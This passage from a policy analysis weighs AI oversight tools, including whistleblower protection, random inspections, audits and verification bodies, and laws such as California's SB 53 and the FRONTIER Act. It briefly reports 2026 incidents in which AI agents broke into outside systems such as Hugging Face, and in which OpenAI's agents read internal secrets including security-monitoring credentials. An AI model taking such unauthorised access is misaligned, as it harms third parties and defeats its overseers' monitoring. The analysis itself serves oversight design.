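No employee is known to have been the first to reveal any of these incidents. Insiders may have played a larger part than the table shows, because the *Wall Street Journal* broke two of the stories and someone at one of the companies could have tipped it off.

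### Slow detection, slow reporting or concealment

Most of the delay at OpenAI and Anthropic was in detection. At OpenAI, nearly eight weeks passed between the first sighting of the message board and the alert that exposed the agents. The company announced its involvement the day after linking them to Hugging Face. Anthropic missed the earliest break-in for about three months, but told the victims within three days of finding it and the public within six.

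If the companies' dates are right, neither record suggests concealment. OpenAI was slower to disclose how many warnings it had missed. It made the June alert public on 26 August, two months after its staff decided to let the test continue. The delay may be innocent, since such a complex investigation takes time, but it meant that early accounts of the incident made the company's monitoring look better than it was.

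Google did not learn of the break-ins until Irregular told it two to three months after they happened, and it then kept them from the public for about seven weeks, while competitors were disclosing similar breaches. This was partial concealment, even if Google sincerely thought the matter was minor. It was much less serious than deleting a dangerous test result, because Google did not hide the break-ins from the victims.

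Auditors and inspectors could distinguish between these explanations by comparing when the incident happened, when somebody at the company first knew about it, and when the company told outsiders. The second date is the hardest to establish. In OpenAI's case it could be late May, when a team saw the message board, or 20 July, when investigators understood what the agents had done. A company that must report incidents within a fixed time of learning about them has a reason to prefer the later date.

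### The failures that left no trace outside

These cases are weak evidence of how well each tool detects AI failures in general. Like the fraud surveys, they include only failures that somebody found and that later became public. All except the GPT-6.1 Astra case left traces on other people's systems that victims or outside researchers could find. Those traces also gave the developer a reason to come forward, since the victims might eventually have identified it.

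Rushed testing and a bad safety culture leave no such traces. The table has no case of rushed testing, but we can infer almost nothing from that about how often developers cut tests short in 2026. Insider disclosure may therefore look weak here mainly because most of the cases are break-ins, which outsiders can also find.

Failures like OpenAI's might stay hidden when there is no outside victim to raise the alarm. Besides attacking Hugging Face, the agents read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's internal systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. If they had attacked only OpenAI, the company could have repaired the damage without telling anyone.

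## How the tools strengthen or weaken one another

Suppose three oversight tools each find 40 per cent of a developer's failures. If they miss failures independently, the chance that all three miss a given failure is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.22, so together they find about 78 per cent. If two of them instead rely on the same information from the company and miss the same failures, those two count as a single tool, and the total falls to 1 − 0.6², or 64 per cent.

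A weaker tool that detects different failures would add more than the duplicate. If the third tool found only 20 per cent of failures, all of which the other two had missed, the three together would find 84 per cent.

Even tools that share no information can miss the same failures, because some failures, probably including those that are deliberately concealed, are hard for anyone to find. Suppose half of all failures are hard, and three tools each find 70 per cent of the easy failures and 10 per cent of the hard ones. Each tool alone finds 40 per cent of all failures. Together, they find 97 per cent of the easy failures but only 27 per cent of the hard ones, or 62 per cent overall.

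A tool's value therefore depends on whether it can catch what the others miss. Brundage and colleagues note that auditors at the lower assurance levels rely more on information from the company. If a vice-president deletes the hospital-network result from the safety report, an auditor, a regulator and an insurer could all read the same false report. An employee who saw the original result would know the report was false. But even that employee wouldn't know about a capability that nobody has discovered, so someone also has to test the model.

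### Using one tool to direct another

When tools search for failures separately, each new one adds less than the last. In the first example, the first tool finds 40 of 100 failures, the second adds 24 and the third adds about 14. But when tools do different parts of the same job, each makes the others more useful.

An auditor who samples a developer's tests will probably miss a single bad one, but can go straight to it if a tester identifies it. Similarly, an engineer on the release team can tell an outside evaluator whether the developer supplied the version of the model it plans to release, which the evaluator usually can't determine alone.

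Evaluators can help insiders too. Suppose an employee tells a state attorney general that a model can break into hospital networks, and the company denies it. The attorney general's lawyers can't settle this by reading documents, but an evaluator with access to the model could try the attack on a simulated network. If it works, the attorney general no longer has to rely on the employee's word. If it fails, the employee may still be right, because the model may be capable of more than it did in the test.

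Published commitments make it easier for an employee to connect a vague worry to a reportable breach. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the California law protects any employee who reports a violation of it, including a large developer's failure to follow its own safety framework. If the company has broken no law, SB 53 protects only certain safety staff, and they need reasonable cause to believe that the danger they report could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

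Specific commitments make it easier for employees to report violations. An engineer who learns that her company cut its testing to nine days only has to compare two numbers if its framework promised six weeks, but if it promised "appropriate" testing, she may have to argue that the shorter test could lead to a catastrophe. A legal duty to undergo audits would also help, because staff could report managers who hid records from the auditor. But a developer that writes its own framework can reduce what its staff can report by promising less, so an outside standard would give employees a stronger basis for reporting.

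A duty to report incidents can also lead a company to tell its staff more. Under SB 53, a developer has 24 hours to report a critical incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. LawAI points out that employees who don't know whether the company has reported an incident may go to the Attorney General themselves. The company can avoid that by telling them it has made the report.

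Protecting whistleblowers who work for auditors and evaluators would help guard against auditors who go easy on their clients, as many client-paid auditors in Gujarat did. A junior auditor whose manager told her to soften a finding could report the instruction to an authority. But SB 53 doesn't protect outside evaluators' staff, even if they take part in a government investigation, and LawAI notes that California's general whistleblower law excludes contractors too.

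Reports from an AI auditor's staff would also need a recipient. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of American listed companies. The new body could revoke an AI auditor's accreditation, and could investigate staff complaints about the auditor without first establishing that the developer's model was dangerous.

### When an inspection reveals who spoke

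An inspector who acts on a tip may expose the person who gave it. If a regulator first inspects a company a week after one engineer saw a deleted test result, managers can guess who reported it without seeing the report.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel analyse this problem in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019). Their model has an agent who may misbehave, a monitor who observes the agent, and a principal who can intervene. The monitor can send the principal a message that the principal can't verify, and the agent can threaten to punish the monitor if the principal intervenes. In AI oversight, the agent would be a developer, the monitor an employee and the principal a regulator.

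A regulator that inspects whenever an employee reports a problem, and never otherwise, may receive no reports. The developer can threaten to ruin the employee's career if an inspector ever arrives. If she believes the threat, she stays silent and no inspector comes. The developer then never has to carry out the threat, so it loses almost nothing by silencing her.

If the regulator sometimes inspects without having received a report, an inspection no longer proves that an employee spoke. A developer that carries out a threat to punish whistleblowers will then sometimes punish an engineer who said nothing, and lose a skilled worker for no benefit. This gives the developer less reason to make such threats. But the regulator has to use some of its inspections on companies that nobody has complained about.

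A small example shows how well random inspections can hide a whistleblower's report. Suppose only one engineer knows of a failure, and her managers think there is a 10 per cent chance that she will report it during some period. The regulator always inspects after a report, and otherwise inspects with probability *b*. Once an inspector arrives, the chance that she reported is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9*b*).

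Brazil's audits of local governments provide realistic values for *b*. The federal government chose municipalities by lottery, and J-PAL's *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil* puts the chance of an audit at 1.3 per cent in a single lottery. Over a mayor's term, the chance was 8.6 to 26.4 per cent, depending on the state.

| Chance of an inspection without a report | Chance that the engineer reported, once an inspector arrives |
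|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1.3% (one lottery) | 90% |
| 8.6% (a mayor's term, lowest state) | 56% |
| 26.4% (a mayor's term, highest state) | 30% |

Occasional random inspections do little to conceal a whistleblower's role if the regulator acts on tips at once, because managers will suspect a tip when a random visit that week was unlikely. Waiting a few months protects the source better, but the regulator can't wait if the company is about to launch the model. Frequent random inspections would reduce this conflict, and they would be easier to carry out in an industry with only a handful of companies.

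Random inspections can protect a whistleblower even if she is the only witness, which a confidential hotline often can't. *Snitches Get Stitches* (2020) reviewed the cases published by Public Concern at Work, a British whistleblowing charity. It found that in most of them only a few people, and sometimes just one, had known the information, so technology that hides the sender's name would have helped little.

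### How much randomness an auditor needs

Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, study the same problem in AI audits. They assume that the developer knows how the auditor chooses its targets and sees every choice. They limit how much a particular report can raise the probability of any pattern in those choices. If this limit, called δ, is 10 percentage points, watching the audits can raise the developer's chance of guessing correctly whether the report exists by at most 5 points.

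One simple method is for the auditor to sometimes ignore the reports and pick a developer at random. Richter and Kusner prove that this hardly improves on picking at random every time. With five developers and δ at 10 points, the auditor has to ignore the reports at least 87.5 per cent of the time. It will then pick the developer with the most reports at most 30 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance.

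They propose instead adding random noise to each developer's number of reports and auditing the developer with the highest result. For a single audit decision under the same conditions, their formula implies that a developer with ten reports would be chosen at least 85 per cent of the time if the others had none. With one report, it would be chosen about 26 per cent of the time.

Frontier developers may generate only a few reports a year, so the noise could easily hide a single serious warning. An auditor could give more weight to reports with strong evidence, but those reports would then need more noise to hide them. The method has also been tested only in simulations, and it protects people less if they file several reports. If one person files three, the limit on what the developer can learn about that person is three times as loose.

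An audit prompted by a whistleblower's tip may expose the source if it is too narrow. If an inspector immediately asks for a deleted result from a cyber test involving a hospital network, the company learns what the tip was about. She could instead ask for all the cyber tests from that month, but they would take her longer to read.

### Evidence that cover brings people forward

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tested a similar kind of cover at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. They surveyed 2,245 workers about threats and harassment by their direct supervisors, according to VoxDev, a website on development economics. Some workers, chosen at random, answered direct questions. For others, the system recorded a random subset of answers as complaints, whatever the worker had said. No one who saw an individual complaint could tell whether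 it was genuine, but the researchers knew how often the system added false ones and could correct the totals.

With the added cover, the share of workers reporting physical harassment rose from 1.5 per cent under direct questioning to roughly 6 per cent. Reports of sexual harassment rose from 1.8 to roughly 7 per cent, and reports of threats from 9.9 to roughly 14 per cent. Answering a confidential survey is much easier than reporting an employer to the government, so there is no reason to expect AI disclosures to rise by the same amount. But the results suggest that many people who stay silent have something to report.

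Muço (2019), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, studied a case closer to inspections. Muço compared complaints to Brazil's federal audit agency from 2000 to 2012, before and after a lottery selected municipalities for audits. A complaint from a municipality became three to four times as likely once the agency announced an audit there. The likelihood rose by about 5 percentage points in the most corrupt third of municipalities and about 2 in the least corrupt.

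The announcement may have given people cover to report misconduct or convinced them that someone would listen. Muço suggests both explanations, but the figures can't distinguish between them. Local officials may also have reported misconduct early in the hope of lighter punishment, and political opponents may have made malicious complaints. Whichever of these explanations holds, an AI regulator might get more reports if it announced random inspections and invited staff to contact it before each one, though it would still have to sort the honest reports from the malicious ones.

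### How one tool can hamper another

Oversight tools can also weaken one another. Fear of lawsuits can leave a company with fewer candid written records, as at General Motors, which also gives auditors and inspectors less evidence to examine.

Fear of leaks can similarly narrow access. A developer might restrict an alarming test result to three people, or give outside evaluators a summary instead of the logs. Either step could protect real secrets, but together they would make both whistleblowing and outside evaluation less likely to reveal the result. Legal duties to keep test logs and give auditors the originals would reduce this problem, though auditors still could not review unrecorded conversations.

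Heavier penalties may also make reports less useful. In *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, Pei and Strulovici (2019) model a person who can abuse several potential victims, each of whom can report it. If the punishment is large compared with what the abuser gains, the abuser has reason to avoid abusing many people at once. Victims are more willing to report when others are likely to report too, but each victim now has less reason to expect that others were abused. In the model, reports can become almost uninformative, and abuse remains common despite the heavy penalty. Pei and Strulovici propose reducing the punishment as one remedy.

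This model fits a frontier developer only loosely, because several engineers may see the same shortened test, and each then has good reason to think the others could confirm it. The model is more relevant to employees who each suffer separate retaliation. Still, it gives legislators a reason not to assume that threatening executives with prison will bring more witnesses forward.

A clean audit can also discredit a true warning. Suppose a regulator thinks an insider's report has a 30 per cent chance of being right, and an audit then finds nothing. How much the regulator should lower that estimate depends on how likely the audit was to find the failure if it existed.

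| Chance that the audit would find a real failure | Chance that the insider is right after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
| 40% | 20% |
| 5% | 29% |

The last row might describe a brief audit of a company that hides its records well. A clean result from such an audit should hardly change the regulator's view, but the company will probably present it as proof that the insider was wrong. The company might also use the audit in court to argue that she had no reasonable cause to report.

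An ambiguous finding of "unsubstantiated" can make managers less likely to believe later reports. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026) argues that this happens in Britain's National Health Service because managers change jobs often and their successors inherit files that record outcomes but not how investigators reached them. Colleagues who could have supported the earlier report may have stayed silent to avoid scrutiny of their own conduct. This is a theory, not a measured effect, but an AI regulator with high staff turnover could easily have the same problem. It could reduce the risk by recording what each investigation was able to find.

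### Should whistleblower protection come first?

Legislators could also use whistleblower protection as a cheap replacement for testing. Bullock and Arnold make the best-developed case for protecting insiders without waiting for the other tools, though they don't propose replacing testing. They argue that protection places very little burden on companies, is easy to enforce, and gives governments information they can't easily get in other ways.

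There is a strong case that whistleblower protections place little burden on companies, because a ban on retaliation doesn't delay a product or require a company to adopt any safety practice. Bullock and Arnold note that even Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the commentator Dean Ball, whom they describe as libertarian-minded, reacted favourably to bills of this kind. But employees who disclose still risk their careers, and a regulator has to pay people to investigate the reports, so making good use of disclosures costs more than passing the law.

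Legislators can ban retaliation without first agreeing on how to test a model or audit a developer, but someone still has to decide which dangers qualify for protection. LawAI worries that SB 53's threshold will deter employees because they can't calculate how much harm a new risk might cause. A danger of 49 deaths, for example, seems to fall short of the threshold. An employee has to estimate the harm before she knows whether the law protects her. However, she needs only reasonable cause for her belief, and a broader law could drop the numerical threshold, as the pending federal bill would.

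The next premise is that the alternatives will stay mostly voluntary in the United States. Federal law still requires neither evaluations nor audits, as Bullock and Arnold expected. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) made a similar argument about discriminatory algorithms. Because legislators were reluctant to act, she turned to codes of conduct, impact statements and whistleblower protection. She added that stronger regulation could still be desirable, so her article doesn't support whistleblower protection as a permanent substitute for regulation.

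Bullock and Arnold argue that insiders would remain valuable even if regulators had other good sources. They cite the SEC, which had awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012. But the SEC has investigators and legal powers, and it pays an award only after a successful enforcement action. The awards are therefore better evidence for combining disclosure with a capable regulator than for relying on disclosure alone.

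Taken together, the premises support passing whistleblower protection early. They don't support postponing tests, which can find dangers that employees don't know about.

### Does disclosure need a capable regulator first?

The opposite argument is that whistleblower protection adds little until a regulator can check a report and act on it. LawAI supplies much of the evidence for this view, though it doesn't draw that conclusion itself. It criticises SB 53 for protecting too few people and for not making clear what their reports would lead to.

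Companies send their incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, which has no clear power to make them change their behaviour. Employees can report catastrophic risks to the Attorney General, who has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law. They can also go to a federal authority, but none has established jurisdiction over such risks. As a result, largely nobody can act on dangers that are legal, though the Attorney General can sue a company that breaks its own published framework.

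Officials can verify some reports without technical expertise. LawAI says both California offices need access to specialists, but a lawyer can compare six weeks with nine days without knowing how the model works. For a technical claim, the state could hire an outside evaluator, but the evaluator would need access to the model, which may be impossible to get before release unless the company agrees.

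Whistleblower reports can have an effect even if the government doesn't act. Protecting whistleblowers can deter managers from misconduct, and a company's directors can stop a launch themselves. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, update the employee who made the report every month and tell the board about disclosures every quarter. But a report made the day after a board update might not reach the directors for three months, by which time the next model could be nearly ready.

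Supporters of the argument could reply that weak oversight is worse than none. If the first employees to speak lose their jobs and no official acts, others will learn to stay silent. An official who can't verify their reports may also mark them "unsubstantiated" and trust the next one less. These risks are a good reason to build a competent office quickly, but not a good reason to leave employees unprotected in the meantime, because some will speak anyway, as several did at OpenAI in 2024.

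How to divide effort between encouraging reports and getting officials to act on them depends partly on how often officials would act today. In the illustrative disclosure chain, raising the reporting rate from 20 to 30 per cent would increase successful disclosures by half, while raising the rate of action from 50 to 60 per cent would increase them by only a fifth. But if officials act on just 5 per cent of reports, raising that to 15 per cent would triple successful disclosures.

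Nobody appears to have measured these rates for AI. Officials probably act more often on a clear breach of a published framework, because they can compare the framework with the facts and have the power to sue, so protecting whistleblowers may do more good in those cases. If a dangerous model breaks no law, a protected employee could bring the Attorney General excellent evidence that the office has no clear power to use.

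## How laws and bills weight the tools

American states have so far relied mainly on published safety plans, incident reports and protection for some insiders, and are introducing compulsory audits more slowly. The European Union gives its officials much stronger powers, which they have been able to use only since August 2026. Congress has passed nothing comparable, but one bill would require audits, license some of the auditors and let the government halt a model.

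### California: insiders first, audits later

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits of frontier developers and protected their whistleblowers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice, which led to the policy report by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues.

The report treats whistleblower protection, third-party evaluation and public disclosure as complementary, because developers know far more about their models than anyone else and have reasons to withhold some of that knowledge. It cites tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about the harm from smoking. It also recommends legal protection for outside researchers, since a developer could otherwise ban them from its service for testing a model. Incident reports would add evidence about harm that occurs after a model's release. The report does not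 rank these tools or endorse a bill.

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, follows most of this advice but doesn't require outside evaluation. An earlier version would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. Since 1 January 2026, large developers have had to publish a framework and follow it. All frontier developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk. The framework must describe how the company uses outside assessors, but a company could comply while using them very little.

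SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about a model's catastrophic risks or how the company manages them. Large developers may not misrepresent how well they follow their own frameworks. A company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

SB 53's ban on misleading statements makes its whistleblower section more useful. Suppose a vice-president deletes the result on hospital-network attacks from a safety report, and such attacks could kill more than 50 people. The published report is then probably misleading in a way that SB 53 forbids, so the law protects any employee who reports it to the Attorney General, including those outside the safety team. If the employee sues over retaliation, SB 53 applies the standard of proof that Ganz and Koch want in federal law, which puts most of the burden on the company.

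LawAI considers SB 53's whistleblower protection too narrow and the officials who receive reports too weak. Other critics worry that nobody independent checks what a company publishes, so a developer with a vague framework can easily follow it. Opponents of state regulation want a single national rule, and Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that one aim of the federal bill is to avoid a patchwork of state laws. The patchwork objection is fairly weak while state laws are similar, because a developer can use much the same framework for all of them, but it will become stronger as states add different audit requirements.

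Another California bill, SB 813, addresses the lack of audits. As introduced in 2025, it would have let private bodies approved by the Attorney General certify AI developers. A certified developer could have used the certificate as a defence if sued over harm from its model. This would have given developers a reason to accept audits voluntarily. But it would also have made lenient auditors more valuable to them, because the certificate would have protected them in court as well as helping their reputation. The experiment in Gujarat suggests that this legal protection would be risky if developers chose who certified them.

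AB 1405 would regulate the auditors instead. Its 2025 text requires AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, gives the public a way to report an auditor's misconduct, and forbids auditors from retaliating against staff who go to the authorities. An auditor whose manager told her to soften a finding would have somewhere to report this and some protection, neither of which SB 53 provides. However, the bill would not require developers to hire auditors.

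### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, but most reports are due within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53. A new office within the state's financial regulator will oversee the law.

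The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but New York's general labour law protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger breaks no law. The labour law also covers former employees and many independent contractors. An engineer outside the safety team who reports a lawful danger may therefore have better protection in New York than in California. She has to try to tell her employer before going to an authority unless an exception applies, such as a reasonable fear that the employer would destroy evidence.

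Illinois goes further on audits with SB 315, which requires annual audits of large developers from 2028. The state's general whistleblower law already covers reports of substantial dangers, even when no law has been broken. The delay before audits begin leaves Congress plenty of time to override the requirement.

The White House has also opposed bills in other states. Utah's HB 286 would have required safety plans and incident reports and given whistleblowers a right to sue. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a state House committee without dissent but died in the state senate after the administration wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to it.

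The EU's AI Act covers more models than the American laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can enforce these duties with the inspection powers and fines described earlier. A separate directive will make software producers liable for harm from defective products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, even if they were not careless.

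In November 2025 the Commission's AI Office opened an encrypted channel for insiders to report violations anonymously. The EU's whistleblower directive did not cover reports of AI Act breaches until 2 August 2026, so for the first eight months an employee who used the channel had protection only if the report also concerned an area the directive already covered, such as product safety.

The directive protects more people than SB 53 does. It covers contractors, former employees and people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers, so it would probably protect the outside evaluator's employee in the earlier example. Unlike most American laws, it also protects some disclosures to the press, such as those made when officials have failed to act in time or the public faces an imminent danger.

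The EU Whistleblower Directive protects only reports of lawbreaking, but this limit matters less in Europe because the AI Act requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A company that ignores a serious danger it knows about may well be breaching that duty. The directive's main weakness for frontier AI is that it works through the laws of EU member states, which probably can't stop a San Francisco company from dismissing a Californian engineer who wrote to EU regulators.

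### The federal whistleblower bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, deals only with insider disclosure. It would protect current and former employees of AI companies, as well as independent contractors, who report a violation of federal law, a security weakness that might let a foreign power steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger. This would close much of the gap in nationwide protection for workers who report dangers that break no law.

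LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2026) says the bill would let an employee report to Congress, the Justice Department or her own managers. If the company retaliated, she could win her job back and twice her lost pay. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) says the bill would give her six years to file a claim but would pay no rewards.

The bill has support from both parties. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, twenty-two groups sent a letter backing it to the chairman of the Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions. That committee, not the one Grassley chairs, has jurisdiction over the bill.

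In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate approve a measure without a recorded vote if no senator objects. The attempt failed, and Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on 5 November.

This failure is weak evidence of the bill's overall support, since a single senator can block unanimous consent. Earlier that month, Rand Paul blocked Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act the same way (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Like the liability bills, the whistleblower bill will expire in early January unless Congress passes it first.

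### The FRONTIER Act: audits without whistleblower protection

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act that combined audits with whistleblower protection. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, large developers would have had to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the government to assess them. The draft also forbade AI companies to retaliate against employees or contractors who lawfully reported violations of federal AI law. It offered victims of retaliation reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal costs.

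This protection was narrower than Grassley's because it didn't cover dangers that were legal. But the draft would also have required developers to follow their own frameworks, so an engineer could have reported managers who broke a framework's promise to test for six weeks.

In July the sponsors moved the draft's rules on frontier developers into a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). None of its nine sections protects whistleblowers or forbids retaliation.

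Neither sponsor appears to have explained the omission publicly. The most likely reason is procedural. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the June draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it up by subject. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, while protection from dismissal is mainly a matter of employment law. Obernolte also co-sponsors the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, so he may have expected that bill to fill the gap. With the subjects split, Congress could require audits without protecting the people who know what an auditor should look for.

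The bill's duties increase with a developer's size, measured over the previous three years.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties, including those of lower tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a framework; register; hire an auditor every year |
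| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed IVO, which reports at least every six months |

The annual audit checks whether the company follows its framework. The IVO also judges whether the framework is good enough, so a very large developer couldn't pass by promising little. For both checks, the company would have to provide unredacted records and access to staff.

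Suppose a very large developer promises six weeks of tests but allows only nine days, and a tester wants to stop the launch. Under SB 53, California's Attorney General can sue for a penalty but has no clear way to delay the release. The FRONTIER Act would let the federal Attorney General, and state attorneys general who opt in, ask a court to order compliance. A judge could perhaps require the missing tests before the launch, if the lawyers moved quickly enough.

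The tester could also use a confidential channel that the bill would open to the public. But the channel is for critical safety incidents, such as stolen model weights or loss of control, and a shortened test probably isn't one. The responsible official, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, must review each report from a developer but only "may" review those from the public. If the company found out and fired her, the bill would give her no remedy. California's general whistleblower law would probably protect her for reporting a violation of federal law, but a colleague in a state without such a law would not have that protection.

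In the case of the deleted hospital-network result, an IVO could demand the original if a witness told it that one existed. It would also send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so managers could not soften it first. The bill would therefore give investigators good ways to follow up a tip, but it would do almost nothing to encourage people to come forward.

Under the bill, an IVO that discovers an unexpected capability must file a supplementary report within seven days if it concludes that its earlier assessment no longer holds. If it thinks the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. These requirements apply only after someone has noticed a problem, and the bill can't guarantee that the IVO's tests will reveal one.

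A duty to report within 72 hours might also have alerted the government sooner to some of 2026's break-ins. Google learned of Gemini's break-ins at the end of July and told the public on 18 September. If they counted as a loss of control, the bill's deadline would have fallen in early August. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, and Google could have argued that Gemini had stopped by itself. The 72 hours would also have started when the company knew enough to reasonably believe an incident had happened, and that date would have been open to dispute in OpenAI's case. After the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

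### Who would check the verifiers

Very large developers would choose and hire their own IVOs, much as the factories in Gujarat chose their auditors. The government would license the IVOs, write conflict-of-interest rules and revoke licences for poor work. Gujarat also certified its auditors and could withdraw certification, but that didn't make them honest.

The bill has some advantages over Gujarat's old system. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings, much like the re-checks in the experiment. Frequent extra assessments would also give whistleblowers the same kind of cover as random inspections. But the bill doesn't require any, and officials might wait to order one until they had reason to suspect a problem.

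IVOs would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed. The exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some immunity, few firms might accept work that could expose them to billions of dollars in claims. But immunity also removes a reason to be careful. An IVO that followed all the government's rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

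Supporters of the bill see licensing as a way to keep up with a changing technology. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the idea of independent verification, praises it for letting verifiers compete to improve their methods instead of fixing one test in law. But Fathom also wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. The bill requires a developer to answer an IVO's recommendations within 14 days but doesn't expressly require it to carry them out. A company could describe an inadequate fix and receive a bad opinion from its IVO, and the public might never find out. It would have to publish a redacted copy of the original assessment, but the IVO's opinion of the fix would go to the Under Secretary, and the bill doesn't require anyone to publish that opinion.

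The bill would also override some state laws. States could not impose new duties on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, third-party audits or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 as examples of such laws. The bill could therefore override Illinois's audit requirement before any audits begin.

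The federal bill would probably leave state bans on retaliation in place, since employee protection isn't on its list of state rules to preempt. But SB 53 protects most employees only when they report a violation of SB 53 itself. If Congress cancelled the state duty to publish and follow a framework, these employees would have fewer violations to report, and the federal bill has no protection to replace what they would lose.

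By late November Trahan was revising the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that the new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Broadband Breakfast reports that, according to a summary Trahan released on 19 November, the bill would leave more protective state laws in place. Neither account mentions whistleblower protection. If the revision doesn't restore it, leaving SB 53 intact would at least preserve the protection California's employees have now.

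### Permission, emergency stops and bans

Some legislators want to make developers meet government requirements before they release a model. In 2023, Sam Altman suggested to a Senate committee that an agency license the most capable models, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed such an agency later that year. Their 2025 Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would forbid companies to release an advanced model unless they took part in a federal testing programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. This is weaker than a full licence because companies would have to take part in the tests but not necessarily pass them.

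The best argument for licensing is that it applies before anyone is hurt and requires the company to supply the evidence. Liability works poorly for catastrophes that would bankrupt the developer, and a whistleblower can warn of a danger but can't stop a launch. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed mandatory third-party testing in June 2026.

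The main difficulty with licensing is deciding what developers must prove about a model. Suppose 2 of every 100 models are dangerous, and an agency's tests catch 80 per cent of dangerous models but wrongly reject 10 per cent of safe ones. The agency would block 1.6 dangerous models and delay 9.8 safe ones, or about six safe models for each dangerous one. That might be well worth doing if a dangerous model could kill thousands of people, but perhaps not if it could only help with petty fraud. Licensing could also favour large companies that can afford long applications. And a licence required only for public release would not have covered the research model that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to release it.

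The FRONTIER Act requires large developers to register before they develop or operate a frontier model. They have to identify their owners and contacts and pay a fee. Registration isn't a licence, since the text gives officials no express power to reject a complete application because a model is unsafe.

The bill's main power to stop a company is the emergency order, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would take effect as soon as the company received it and last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and be renewable. The draft that Wiblin criticised was weaker because the Secretary would first have had to persuade a court. A company that ignored a provisional order for the full 45 days could owe $450 million, and people who wilfully broke the order could go to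 prison for up to ten years.

The timetable could still be tight. A company has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. If both use all their time, only five days remain to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. The Secretary also needs evidence of a present or impending catastrophic risk, so the power would help little against a bad safety culture or a shortened test that might have found nothing.

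The government has already restricted models without such a law. In June 2026 it imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then lifted the controls by the end of the month. Lau and colleagues report that members of Congress from both parties questioned the legal basis for the controls. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency procedure the only way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would better protect developers from arbitrary orders, but officials would have no alternative if the procedure proved too slow.

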